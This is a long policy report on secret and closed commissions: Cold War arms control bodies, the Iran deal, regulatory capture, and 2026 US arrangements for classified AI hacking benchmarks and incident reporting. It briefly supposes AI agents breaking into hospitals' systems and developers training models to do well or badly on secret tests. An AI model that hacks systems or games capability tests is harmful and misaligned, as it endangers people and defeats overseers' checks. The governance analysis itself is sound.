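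American law cannot require the executive to give legislators a document it does not hold. In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a confidential "roadmap" for resolving questions about Iran's past weapons research. Nima Gerami of the Washington Institute, a think tank, writes that the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, met senators behind closed doors that August and reportedly told them that his agency's rules prevented him from sharing the details. The secrecy also became an issue in Iran's parliament. The Washington Institute's *Iran Debates the IAEA Roadmap* suggests that President Rouhani's government insisted on secrecy partly to quieten criticism at home.

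### Do people accept open decisions more readily?

In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the Swedish political scientists Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam tested how transparency affects legitimacy by giving participants short, invented accounts of representatives making decisions in schools. The researchers varied how much participants learned about the process and the reasons for the decisions, then asked how acceptable the procedure was.

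Openness made people more willing to accept the procedure, but representatives could gain much of that benefit by deciding in private and carefully explaining the decision afterwards. Opening the meeting itself worked better only when the representatives behaved almost like ideal debaters, listening to each other and arguing on the merits, and few arms negotiations would meet that standard.

In another experiment published in 2014, de Fine Licht found that openness helped less when officials had to weigh human life and well-being against other goals than when they dealt with culture and leisure. People may dislike seeing anyone make such a trade-off, however carefully. An AI commission would face the same difficulty if it had to decide how much risk of a catastrophe to accept.

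In a survey experiment in four countries, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) varied how they described international organisations' procedures and results, then measured people's confidence in the organisations. Both procedures and results mattered, but fewer features of either affected confidence in security organisations than in economic ones. A security commission may therefore gain less from looking open than a trade body would.

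These studies measure what people think just after reading a few sentences about a decision. The participants had little at stake and no political party telling them what to think. The experiments also did not reproduce the Joint Commission case, in which people learned of a decision from a leak after their government had promised openness. The results support giving reasons for decisions, but they cannot show how much trust a government loses when someone exposes a secret.

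### States outside a US-Chinese bargain

A bargain between Washington and Beijing could affect countries that had no part in it. The two governments might agree which models are safe to export, or stay silent about an AI agent that had also broken into a third country's hospitals. In IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the United Nations makes the general case for including other states, arguing that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

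This gives outsiders a good claim to see rules that will bind them in practice and to be heard before the rules are final, but a much weaker claim to sit in every meeting. More than 190 delegations could not keep a discussion of a flaw in a power network's defences private, and some of them might exploit the flaw.

China says it wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with the United States meant this position had changed, and whether the dialogue could be a sufficient framework for the world (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated the preference for the UN and said China was also willing to talk to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental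 dialogue*, 2026). He did not say whether the dialogue would be sufficient.

The two positions are compatible if the bilateral talks deal only with dangers between the two countries, but harder to reconcile if the talks produce rules for everyone. In October China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China has also announced a World AI Cooperation Organization under its own leadership, according to Yeniçağ's *Çin'den küresel yapay zeka yönetimi çağrısı*. Supporting the UN wins China goodwill among developing countries and has so far required few concessions, so its statements are weak evidence of what it would give up to let the UN decide.

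The Independent International Scientific Panel is one of two new UN bodies for AI. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve independently of governments and companies (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers subjects from security to child safety. The panel warned in a statement that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

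The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, gives every government an equal seat and also admits companies, academics and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, governments' top priority was help with building their own capabilities, while most other groups' was safety. In their September summary, the chairs recorded continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek common understandings on priorities before a UN review that September.

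Neither body can inspect a data centre or approve a bargain between Washington and Beijing. The panel could still help outsiders judge such a bargain by giving them scientific advice that doesn't come from either government. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that this is difficult because the scientists have to stay free of political influence while also taking account of political realities so that governments will use their work.

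The Iran deal suggests a modest way to include outsiders. Countries that wanted to sell Iran nuclear-related goods needed the Joint Commission's approval, so the commission agreed to try to answer their questions about procurement within nine working days. It also had to report to the UN Security Council at least every six months. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report by the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2016) was the second of these public reports. But the reports dealt mainly with procurement, so they were little help to a government that wanted to know about hot cells or uranium in waste.

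### Remedies

Publishing a commission's mandate and results is the most useful step for the widest audience. The JCPOA's Joint Commission did this much better in January 2017 than it had a year earlier. *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) set out what would happen to uranium stuck in the equipment of an idle Iranian plant. Iran would flush the equipment with depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Once the IAEA had checked the output, the remaining uranium would no longer count towards the limit on Iran's enriched uranium, provided that for 15 years Iran built nothing that could recover it.

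The commission made the decision on 10 January and the IAEA published it two days later, according to the IAEA's page on the commission's communications. Albright and Stricker's institute still objected, warning in its *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* that the mixing might be incomplete and reversible. But the objection was about chemistry, so other experts could check it, and nobody had to rely on unnamed officials to learn what the commission had decided.

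Delayed release suits facts that are dangerous only for a time. A commission could describe a software flaw once engineers have repaired it, or a negotiating position once the agreement is in force. The delay should be short enough that someone can still be held accountable for the decision. The CIA held back some of the Standing Consultative Commission's minutes for about thirty years, which was far too long for that. Governments also need to set the release date in advance. Otherwise they can wait for a leak and then publish only what has already become embarrassing.

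Cleared legislators can read material kept from the public, but they may be unable to act on it openly. The Obama administration told Congress in confidence about the main Joint Commission decisions, so a member who disliked one could not explain why to voters. Such briefings work better if legislators can also withhold money or demand publication. The briefings do nothing for people abroad, and an American committee's approval would not reassure many governments in Africa or Asia.

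An independent summary could reach all these people without exposing the evidence. The IAEA's public reports on Iran's heavy water worked this way, but their value depended on what the agency chose or was allowed to include. After the deal took effect, the agency stopped reporting how much enriched uranium Iran produced each month and how much it held, according to Bauer and Clawson. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* attributes the lack of information partly to the deal's confidentiality rules and partly to new resolutions by the Security Council and the IAEA. The next year, experts met privately to discuss how the deal's institutions could tell the public more, and the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Roundtable Findings* (2017) warned that without more disclosure, public debate would be "largely uninformed".

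An AI agreement could avoid some of this by requiring each summary to list the number of inspections, alarms and unresolved questions, among other things. Whoever writes the summary would need access to the confidential evidence and the right to publish a disagreement with the commission. The UN's scientific panel would have trouble writing these summaries because its members would need secrets from both governments, and each government would probably want to choose who received its own.

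Bauer and Clawson suggested that Washington use the Joint Commission's consensus rule to block further decisions until the commission became more open. It would be simpler for an AI agreement to reverse the confidentiality rule from the start, making every decision public unless all members agree to withhold it. A single government could then insist on publication. Members who wanted secrecy might instead make informal, unwritten decisions, so the agreement should also make unpublished decisions expire after a fixed period unless members record and renew them.

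## What makes such bodies effective, and how are they captured?

Closed bodies have had very different jobs, but three results show whether one was effective. It can produce an agreement that governments adopt and can carry out. It can settle complaints, so that the disputed activity stops or the side that complained accepts an explanation. It can correct errors, including its own, when better evidence appears.

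A body can do one of these things well and another badly. The Standing Consultative Commission ended the SA-5 dispute without establishing the facts. The Conference of Experts quickly agreed on a plan, but Fedorov later resisted correcting it.

### Eight bodies compared

The last body in the table, the Ad Hoc Group, tried from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no way to verify compliance.

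| Body | Mandate | Independent data | Members' expertise | Access to leaders | Secrecy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilienthal's consultants (1946) | Plan the control of atomic energy | American secrets, nothing from the Soviets | A physicist and four managers | Good, through Acheson | Secret evidence, published report | A clear plan, but no agreement |
| Conference of Experts (1958) | Judge how well a network could detect nuclear tests | One deep underground explosion | Physicists and seismologists | Poor on the American side | Private talks, published conclusions | An agreed plan, in doubt within months |
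| Group of Scientific Experts (from 1976) | Design and test a seismic data exchange | Recordings from up to about sixty countries | Seismologists | Little needed | Mostly open | A design that the 1996 test ban adopted |
| Standing Consultative Commission (1973–2002) | Settle questions about compliance | Each side's satellites and other intelligence | Officials with intelligence advisers | Good, since the president approved American complaints | Secret proceedings | Several early disputes settled, but not Krasnoyarsk |
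| CoCom (1950–1994) | Agree on exports to communist countries | None of its own | Government officials | Through each government | Secret meetings | Decades of controls, but missed the Toshiba fraud |
| Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) | Work out how to verify surplus plutonium | Prototype instruments only | Weapons scientists and IAEA experts | Faded when the presidents changed | Secret measurements | No inspections |
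| Iran deal's Joint Commission (from 2016) | Settle questions about carrying out the deal | IAEA inspections | Diplomats and nuclear experts | Good, since ministers could take over disputes | Decisions secret for most of the first year | Practical questions settled, at a cost in trust |
| Ad Hoc Group (1995–2001) | Negotiate a protocol on biological weapons | Trial visits by member states | Diplomats and scientific advisers | Weak in Washington, where agencies disagreed | Published drafts | No agreement |

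Expertise explains little about these outcomes, because nearly all the bodies had capable members. Several scientists from the successful 1958 conference even took part in the failed test-ban talks of 1959. Secrecy wasn't consistently linked to success either. The Group of Scientific Experts and the Ad Hoc Group were two of the more open bodies, and only one produced anything that governments adopted.

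Independent data seems to matter more. American intelligence could tell that the SA-5 tracking had stopped, and IAEA inspectors could measure Iran's heavy water. CoCom had no data of its own, so dishonest exporters could deceive it. But good data could not make a government act, as the long dispute over Krasnoyarsk showed.

A narrow mandate probably helps too. The Group of Scientific Experts only had to make a data exchange work. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, blames the Ad Hoc Group's failure largely on a mandate that tried to satisfy everyone. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance. Russia insisted on defining the treaty's terms, and Ward suspects it did so to shelter an illegal weapons programme. Developing countries wanted technical aid, and some also wanted to abolish Western export controls. The group worked by consensus, so any government could hold up agreement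 on inspections until it got what it wanted on another issue.

Eight cases are too few to separate these causes, and good relations between states may produce both a busy commission and good compliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that two rivals have 20 disputes in friendly years and 20 in hostile years. They settle 75% of the friendly-year disputes and 25% of the hostile-year ones, whether or not they use their commission. If they take 16 of the friendly-year disputes to the commission but only 4 of the hostile-year ones, the commission will settle 13 of its 20 cases (65%) and other channels will settle 7 of 20 (35%), even though using the commission made no difference.

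Comparing disputes from the same period reduces this problem. The SA-5 and silo-shelter complaints came before the commission within weeks of each other, but the two sides settled the SA-5 complaint much sooner. Relations between the governments were the same, so something about the disputes themselves must have helped determine how quickly they were settled. The Commissioners also signed two understandings in June 1985, when relations were poor. Neither example shows how much worse things would have gone without the commission.

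### What counts as capture

A body that settles disputes efficiently may still settle them in favour of the people it is supposed to check. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem mostly in ordinary regulators, such as those for railways and medicines.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A firm can gain millions from a rule that keeps out competitors, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks.

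Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had become too quick to see capture whenever an industry liked a rule. A rule can be good for both a firm and the public. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to show three things: what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended and worked for that shift. Capture can be strong, leaving the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, or weak, in which case the regulation still does some good.

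Few accusations against a secret commission could meet this standard, because the evidence of intent is usually in files that the accuser can't read. The public interest is also harder to identify in security matters. For example, guarding a model's weights protects the developer's profits and also keeps a dangerous tool from criminals. The beneficiary of capture may also be an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory, which has no shareholders but does have budgets and secrets to defend.

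### How closed bodies come to serve the wrong people

Clearance rules can bias a commission before anyone tries to influence it. Former officials and defence contractors often have clearances already, while an academic may wait months for one and a scientist with close family abroad may never get one. The people who can start immediately are therefore likely to have spent their careers working for the agencies whose claims they are supposed to examine.

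The need for expertise further narrows the choice of members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects governance of the most advanced AI to focus on five to ten very large companies. A commission would struggle to find people who know how those companies train their models but have never worked for them. The weapons laboratories had a similar advantage in expertise during the test-ban debate, and the US government's AI testing centre has the same difficulty finding independent experts today.

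An agency that owns the secrets can also block a finding it dislikes by withholding a document or classifying the paragraph that supports the conclusion. In 1998 the Russian security services interrupted the joint research on monitoring warheads. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an agency that does this is protecting a real secret.

An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to treat it gently. But an official can also impress future employers by mastering the rules and enforcing them strictly, and a regulator who has built the technology is harder to fool. Members' former jobs are therefore a reason to look more closely at a commission's decisions, but they don't prove that anyone has captured it.

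When a regulator works in the open, a rival firm, journalist or judge may notice a biased decision and force officials to explain it. Critics of a closed commission often see only its conclusion, so the same bias can last much longer.

### Team B

In 1976 the US government let outsiders use secret intelligence to challenge its estimates of the Soviet threat. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens who advised the White House, had found weaknesses in the annual National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused the board's first request for a competing assessment because he doubted that an improvised group could do better than the professionals, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to one. Separate teams of outsiders examined Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and strategic objectives.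 The team on strategic objectives became known as Team B.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, William Van Cleave, Seymour Weiss and Generals John Vogt and Daniel Graham as present on 18 August, and notes that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. Several of these men already thought American policy towards Moscow was too trusting. Nobody set up another team to argue that the official estimates exaggerated the threat.

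In the CIA's top-secret *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), Pipes and his colleagues argued that government analysts wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The team believed Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win one. They expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. They also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, although its growth was already slowing. When they found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way of tracking submarines without sound, they suggested that the Soviets might have done so undetected, a claim that no lack of evidence could refute.

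Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reviewed the declassified record and concluded that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms had been wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*. But the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which introduces excerpts from the team's report, praises the report for criticising analysts who looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and says that some of the same faults persist today. Team B seems to have made a good criticism of the analysts' method but a bad forecast of its own.

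The Senate's intelligence committee investigated the episode but did not try to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. In its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the committee accepted that outside experts could legitimately review the estimates and that they had made some valid points, especially on technical questions. But it found that the board and the director had set up the exercise so that the team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

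The selection of members clearly shaped the report, but the report's effect on policy is much harder to show. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment* explored whether these outsiders had contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. They may have, since their conclusions reached the newspapers within weeks and some of them later advised or worked for Ronald Reagan. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Moscow's deployment of new missiles also persuaded Americans to spend more. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Team B is a well-documented case of biased selection but a doubtful case of capture, because there is little sign that its members were serving an industry, and they seem to have believed what they wrote.

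### The biological weapons protocol

The case that industry captured the talks looks stronger for the Ad Hoc Group. American drug and biotechnology companies opposed some of the proposed inspections, the US government weakened them, and in July 2001 it rejected the whole protocol.

The companies had reason to worry. In a chemical plant, the secret may be a single catalyst that the owner can hide from inspectors, but in biology it may be the genes of a living organism, and an inspector who left with a sample could grow more of it. Companies also became warier in 1994, when the State Department mishandled a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana.

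The industry's main American association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), warned that its members could lose trade secrets, reputation and money because of inspections, according to BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. The journalist Lisa Seachrist reported that PhRMA's president and the heads of two other associations wrote to the National Security Advisor and two other senior officials to oppose "clarification visits", in which inspectors would follow up doubts about a country's declarations.

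In Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, industry representatives joined arms control advocates in supporting annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but the two groups disagreed about other visits. Both wanted American law to let a site's own managers decide what inspectors could see, and to let companies comment on proposed inspectors. Managers know best which information is secret, so this arrangement would have given honest companies useful protection. But managers also have the most to hide if something is wrong, and a dishonest company could have used the arrangement to obstruct inspectors.

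Some evidence suggested that companies could be inspected without losing trade secrets. In September 2000 Congress held a hearing on the protocol, transcribed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had visited seven companies that had been inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and those that reported their costs had spent between about $6,000 and $107,000. Brock warned that seven was a very small sample. The companies also made chemicals rather than vaccines. PhRMA declined an invitation to testify at the hearing.

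Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* (2001) adds that other countries had reported 12 trial visits to biological sites, all of which showed that hosts could protect confidential information. But in a later American trial at a government-owned facility, visitors learned a limited amount of proprietary information, according to Brown's *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (2021). They also became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even when the hosts offered other ways to answer their questions. The visit suggested that it was "almost impossible" to show that a site was not doing illegal work.

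### The government's own objections

The Americans had asked for many of the changes that weakened the protocol. Rosenberg lists a ban on taking samples during routine visits, greater host control over access, and loopholes for biodefence laboratories. The Americans also insisted on changing the purpose of random visits from "confirming the accuracy" of declarations to increasing confidence in their consistency. Rosenberg points out that US officials then complained that the text was too weak.

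The limits on samples and access matched what drug companies wanted, but the biodefence loopholes protected the government. Susan Koch of the Defense Department told the hearing that her staff had given classified briefings every quarter to representatives of the department and the defence industry. She said their reactions had "helped to shape" American positions on visits and declarations. These closed briefings gave the people facing inspection a way to influence the rules. A government can hardly write workable rules without asking such people, but it is less obvious that they should be the main outsiders who hear the secret details.

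Ambassador Donald Mahley explained the U.S. rejection of the biological weapons protocol in Geneva on 25 July 2001. In the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that thousands or tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant to the convention, so inspectors would see only a small and nearly random sample. He also argued that most visits would take place in countries unlikely to be cheating, and that the protocol could expose trade secrets and gaps in American biodefence. He added that the Senate might not ratify it and that other delegations wanted to use it against export controls.

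The worry about biodefence was at least partly real. Six weeks later The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly studied the threat by building a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have produced germs. The projects may have been legal, but inspectors would certainly have asked about them.

Rosenberg thinks officials encouraged the companies to complain and used their objections as a "shield" for concerns the officials preferred not to state. European drug companies, some of them branches of the same multinationals, had worked with governments that supported the protocol. If Rosenberg is right, much of the influence went from the government to the industry. She had campaigned for a strong protocol and was not neutral, but the timing gives her account some support. Companies complained throughout, but Mahley's position changed after a new president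 took office. In September 2000 he wrote that he was confident the government could find ways to protect companies' secrets by the time a protocol took effect. Ten months later he called the safeguards insufficient.

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and others had refused to treat the chairman's compromise as the basis for a deal, and Russia disliked it too. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation until that February, so he had a reason to blame other countries too. When delegates met again in July, speakers representing over 50 of the roughly 55 active countries supported finishing the protocol on the basis of the compromise. They might still have disagreed on its details, but their support makes failure look less certain than Ward suggests.

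Industry tried to weaken the proposed visits and probably succeeded. The evidence does not show that it caused the rejection, since the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had their own reasons to avoid inspectors. Not all industry scientists resisted monitoring. A group that CSIS, a Washington think tank, later brought together to plan trial inspections included people with decades of experience in drug companies, one of whom had inspected weapons sites in Iraq. They knew where a company could hide illegal work, which is a reason to include such people on an AI commission, as long as they don't choose which sites to inspect.

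### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise lawmakers and the president on using AI for defence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. The other 14 members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which sold or hoped to sell computing services to the government.

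Supporters could reasonably say that Congress needed people who understood the technology. Critics said that the members' companies would benefit from more government spending on AI. The commission's final report of March 2021 recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also supported a national programme to give academic researchers computing power, some of which the government might have bought from the members' employers. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and firms connected to him had invested in AI companies while he was chairman, though it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules.

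None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that members' interests changed the advice, and many people with no shares in Google also thought that China was catching up and that American universities lacked computers. For most of the first year, few outsiders could look for such evidence. The commission met in private, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sued for access.

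EPIC relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records that a federal agency already has. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the commission was an agency and had to answer requests for records. He rejected the government's argument that he should not read the law literally (EPIC, 2019).

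The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden disagreed in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020). The commission had to meet in public because its members were not federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020). EPIC says the commission then held public meetings and gave it thousands of pages of records. The two sides settled the rest of the case in July 2021, after the commission published its final report.

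The rulings made it possible to compare some of the members' discussions with the commission's recommendations. They did not remove anyone's conflict of interest, and both laws still allow the government to withhold classified material. The advisory committee law also requires a fair balance of views among members, which might have helped with Team B, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce that requirement. A joint commission with China would be even harder to open to scrutiny this way, because neither law gives an American court power over another government's delegates or files.

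### Signs that outsiders could look for

Outsiders can rarely prove that a commission has been captured, but they can look for signs if its rules make them visible.

Recorded dissent is one sign that a commission is independent. If members deal with contested evidence for years and never disagree in writing, either the commission chose people who already agreed or someone is suppressing their objections. Publishing the number of dissents, with an unclassified summary of each, would reveal few secrets. But the count can mislead. Members might argue about details while sharing the assumption that matters most, as a second Team B could have done. The scientists at the 1959 test-ban talks recorded plenty of dissent, but they split along national lines.

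A commission that sometimes reaches conclusions that hurt its members is probably more independent than one that never does. An observer could check whether each recommendation would cost the members' employers money or restrict their agencies. Stigler's theory shows how this test can mislead, since a large AI developer may welcome an expensive safety rule because smaller competitors can't afford to follow it. The observer therefore also has to ask what the rule would cost those competitors. A commission could also make a few recommendations that hurt its members slightly in order to protect a decision that matters much more to them.

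The source of the evidence is easier to check. A commission could report what share of its findings relied on data from outside the firms it supervises, such as inspectors' measurements, chip sales or tests by an independent laboratory. If the share is close to zero, the firms can steer the commission by choosing what to send. A high share would not guarantee accurate findings, though. Team B's members had the government's best intelligence and still got important things wrong. The outside source may also have its own interests. An intelligence agency that wants a bigger budget, for example, may be no more neutral than a company.

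Comparing a commission's early drafts with its final reports can reveal an agency's veto over its conclusions. If conclusions regularly become milder after the agency reviews them, that pattern warrants investigation. An independent reader with a security clearance could make the comparison and publish only how many conclusions changed and in which direction. This would miss conclusions that members leave out of their drafts because they have learned the agency will reject them.

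It also helps to make a commission state some of its predictions as numbers with dates, as Team B did for Soviet Backfire bombers, so that they can be checked later. If honest errors were equally likely to exaggerate or understate a danger, the chance that eight independent errors would all exaggerate it is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. But errors are rarely independent. One mistaken belief about Soviet intentions could have produced all eight without any bad faith, so a lopsided record shows bias but not its cause. The results of such checks also come late. By 1984, when anyone could count the Backfires, Americans had been paying for a military build-up for several years.

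## Which closed bodies deal with AI security now?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which American officials drew up secret tests of how well AI models can hack. By early December his government also had an accord with six technology companies, a task force on what it calls super intelligence, and an agreement with China that the two countries would hold talks and warn each other of AI incidents.

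These bodies differ in whether they can exchange information, negotiate commitments, verify compliance, or enforce it. The Standing Consultative Commission could only exchange information and negotiate, and it relied on each side's satellites for verification, so a body can be useful without all four powers.

### Secret tests before release

The order, number 14409, assigns a small group of national security officials to write classified tests, or benchmarks, of advanced hacking ability and to set a classified threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer to hand it over for up to 30 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The developer can then release the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, presumably so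 they can strengthen their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Developers take part voluntarily.

Officials finished the framework for these tests by their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but officials did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. A few days later, Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many of its details were confidential.

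The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A developer who had them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a criminal could learn from them which attacks to try.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the threshold. A company that knew the threshold might keep its model just below it, but officials can change a secret threshold without the public noticing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is covered if it completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A new model completes 62, and its developer complains that a month's delay will let a competitor get ahead. If officials raised the threshold to 65, the model would no longer be covered, and only people with clearances could ask why.

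The case for keeping the framework's text secret is the weakest, because officials have not classified it and so have not claimed that releasing it would damage national security. They may want to revise it before the public sees it. But journalists can request it from any agency that holds a copy, under the same law that EPIC used against the National Security Commission on AI. The agency could try to refuse on other grounds.

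It made sense to show the draft to the three companies, since their engineers know how long it takes to set up a model for outside testers. But smaller developers and independent researchers had no published draft to comment on. This falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, though it means nobody outside the process can check what the companies asked officials to change.

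### Who checks the National Security Agency?

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, both sets the standards for the tests and decides which models meet them. In the Federation's article, Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's errors. The order also has no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a rejected firm cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

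Liu wants assessors from research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the qualifications for a trusted partner.

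These assessors would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a model failing a test only because someone set up the test badly, but they would be less independent of the agencies. Liu sees their existing work for the agencies as an advantage, but a laboratory that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may hesitate to tell the department that its threshold is wrong.

The NSA also has some reason to set the threshold low. Its staff look for flaws in foreign computer systems, and seeing the most capable models first would help them find more. Developers would like the threshold high, and outsiders cannot see which side is getting its way. There is no sign that the agency has misused the 30 days, and it probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government.

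The tests also cover only hacking, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon. The scheme is voluntary, so officials who found a serious danger would have to persuade the developer to delay the release or find some other law that let them stop it.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

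The signatories agreed to find and fix safety problems. The accord does not require them to tell a regulator about these problems and sets no reporting deadline, according to Delo's commentary *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. No federal law requires such reports either. Some states require AI companies to report incidents or dangerous capabilities, but similar bills in Congress have stalled. A company could therefore discover that its model had broken into a hospital's computers, correct the fault, and comply with the accord without informing the federal government.

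Five days after the signing, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026) and oversees the CIA, the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. The Force is working out how companies should report breaches, hacking and other incidents to the government. Delo points out that it is not a regulator, so it cannot make companies fill in any reporting form it designs.

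An intelligence chief is a reasonable choice to receive such reports. His staff can compare a company's account of an intrusion with what American agencies see abroad, and they can protect details that would help other attackers. But companies may be less frank with him than with a safety agency, especially if they have customers in countries that worry about American spying. Beijing would also have reason to treat any warning sent through his office as an intelligence message.

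### The testing centre and its Chinese counterparts

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, has an annual budget of $15 million, while the British government's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. Delo cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. If CAISSI spent its whole budget examining all 59 American models, it would have about $250,000 for each. Most of them probably don't need such an examination, and the British institute also studies American models. But a single test can occupy several specialists for weeks and use a lot of computing power, so $250,000 would not pay for much testing.

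The accord seems to assume that the companies will do most of the testing themselves. Delo asks what part the government would then play in confirming the results, and whether any agency should have enough computing power to run its own tests. Until someone settles these questions, CAISSI's influence depends largely on what companies let it see.

CAISSI's influence also depends on who receives its results. If it reports privately to the White House, the centre's staff can describe an unrepaired flaw in full, and a company may agree to tests whose results its competitors won't read. The same private report could also let officials ignore bad news about a company they favour. To judge why a report was kept private, one could check whether the centre published its findings after the developer repaired the flaws.

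Chinese officials have more power over their companies, but they have no single agency for AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China has called for safety tests and for safeguards against losing control of a model. The industry ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission and others share supervision with it. Delo reports that some of these agencies lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's newest model or read its internal logs. The government has sent people from the Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission to AI laboratories to discuss whether to limit the release of the most advanced models.

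In both countries, the officials who would represent their government in a dispute over an AI incident may know less about the incident than the company that caused it.

### From Geneva to Washington

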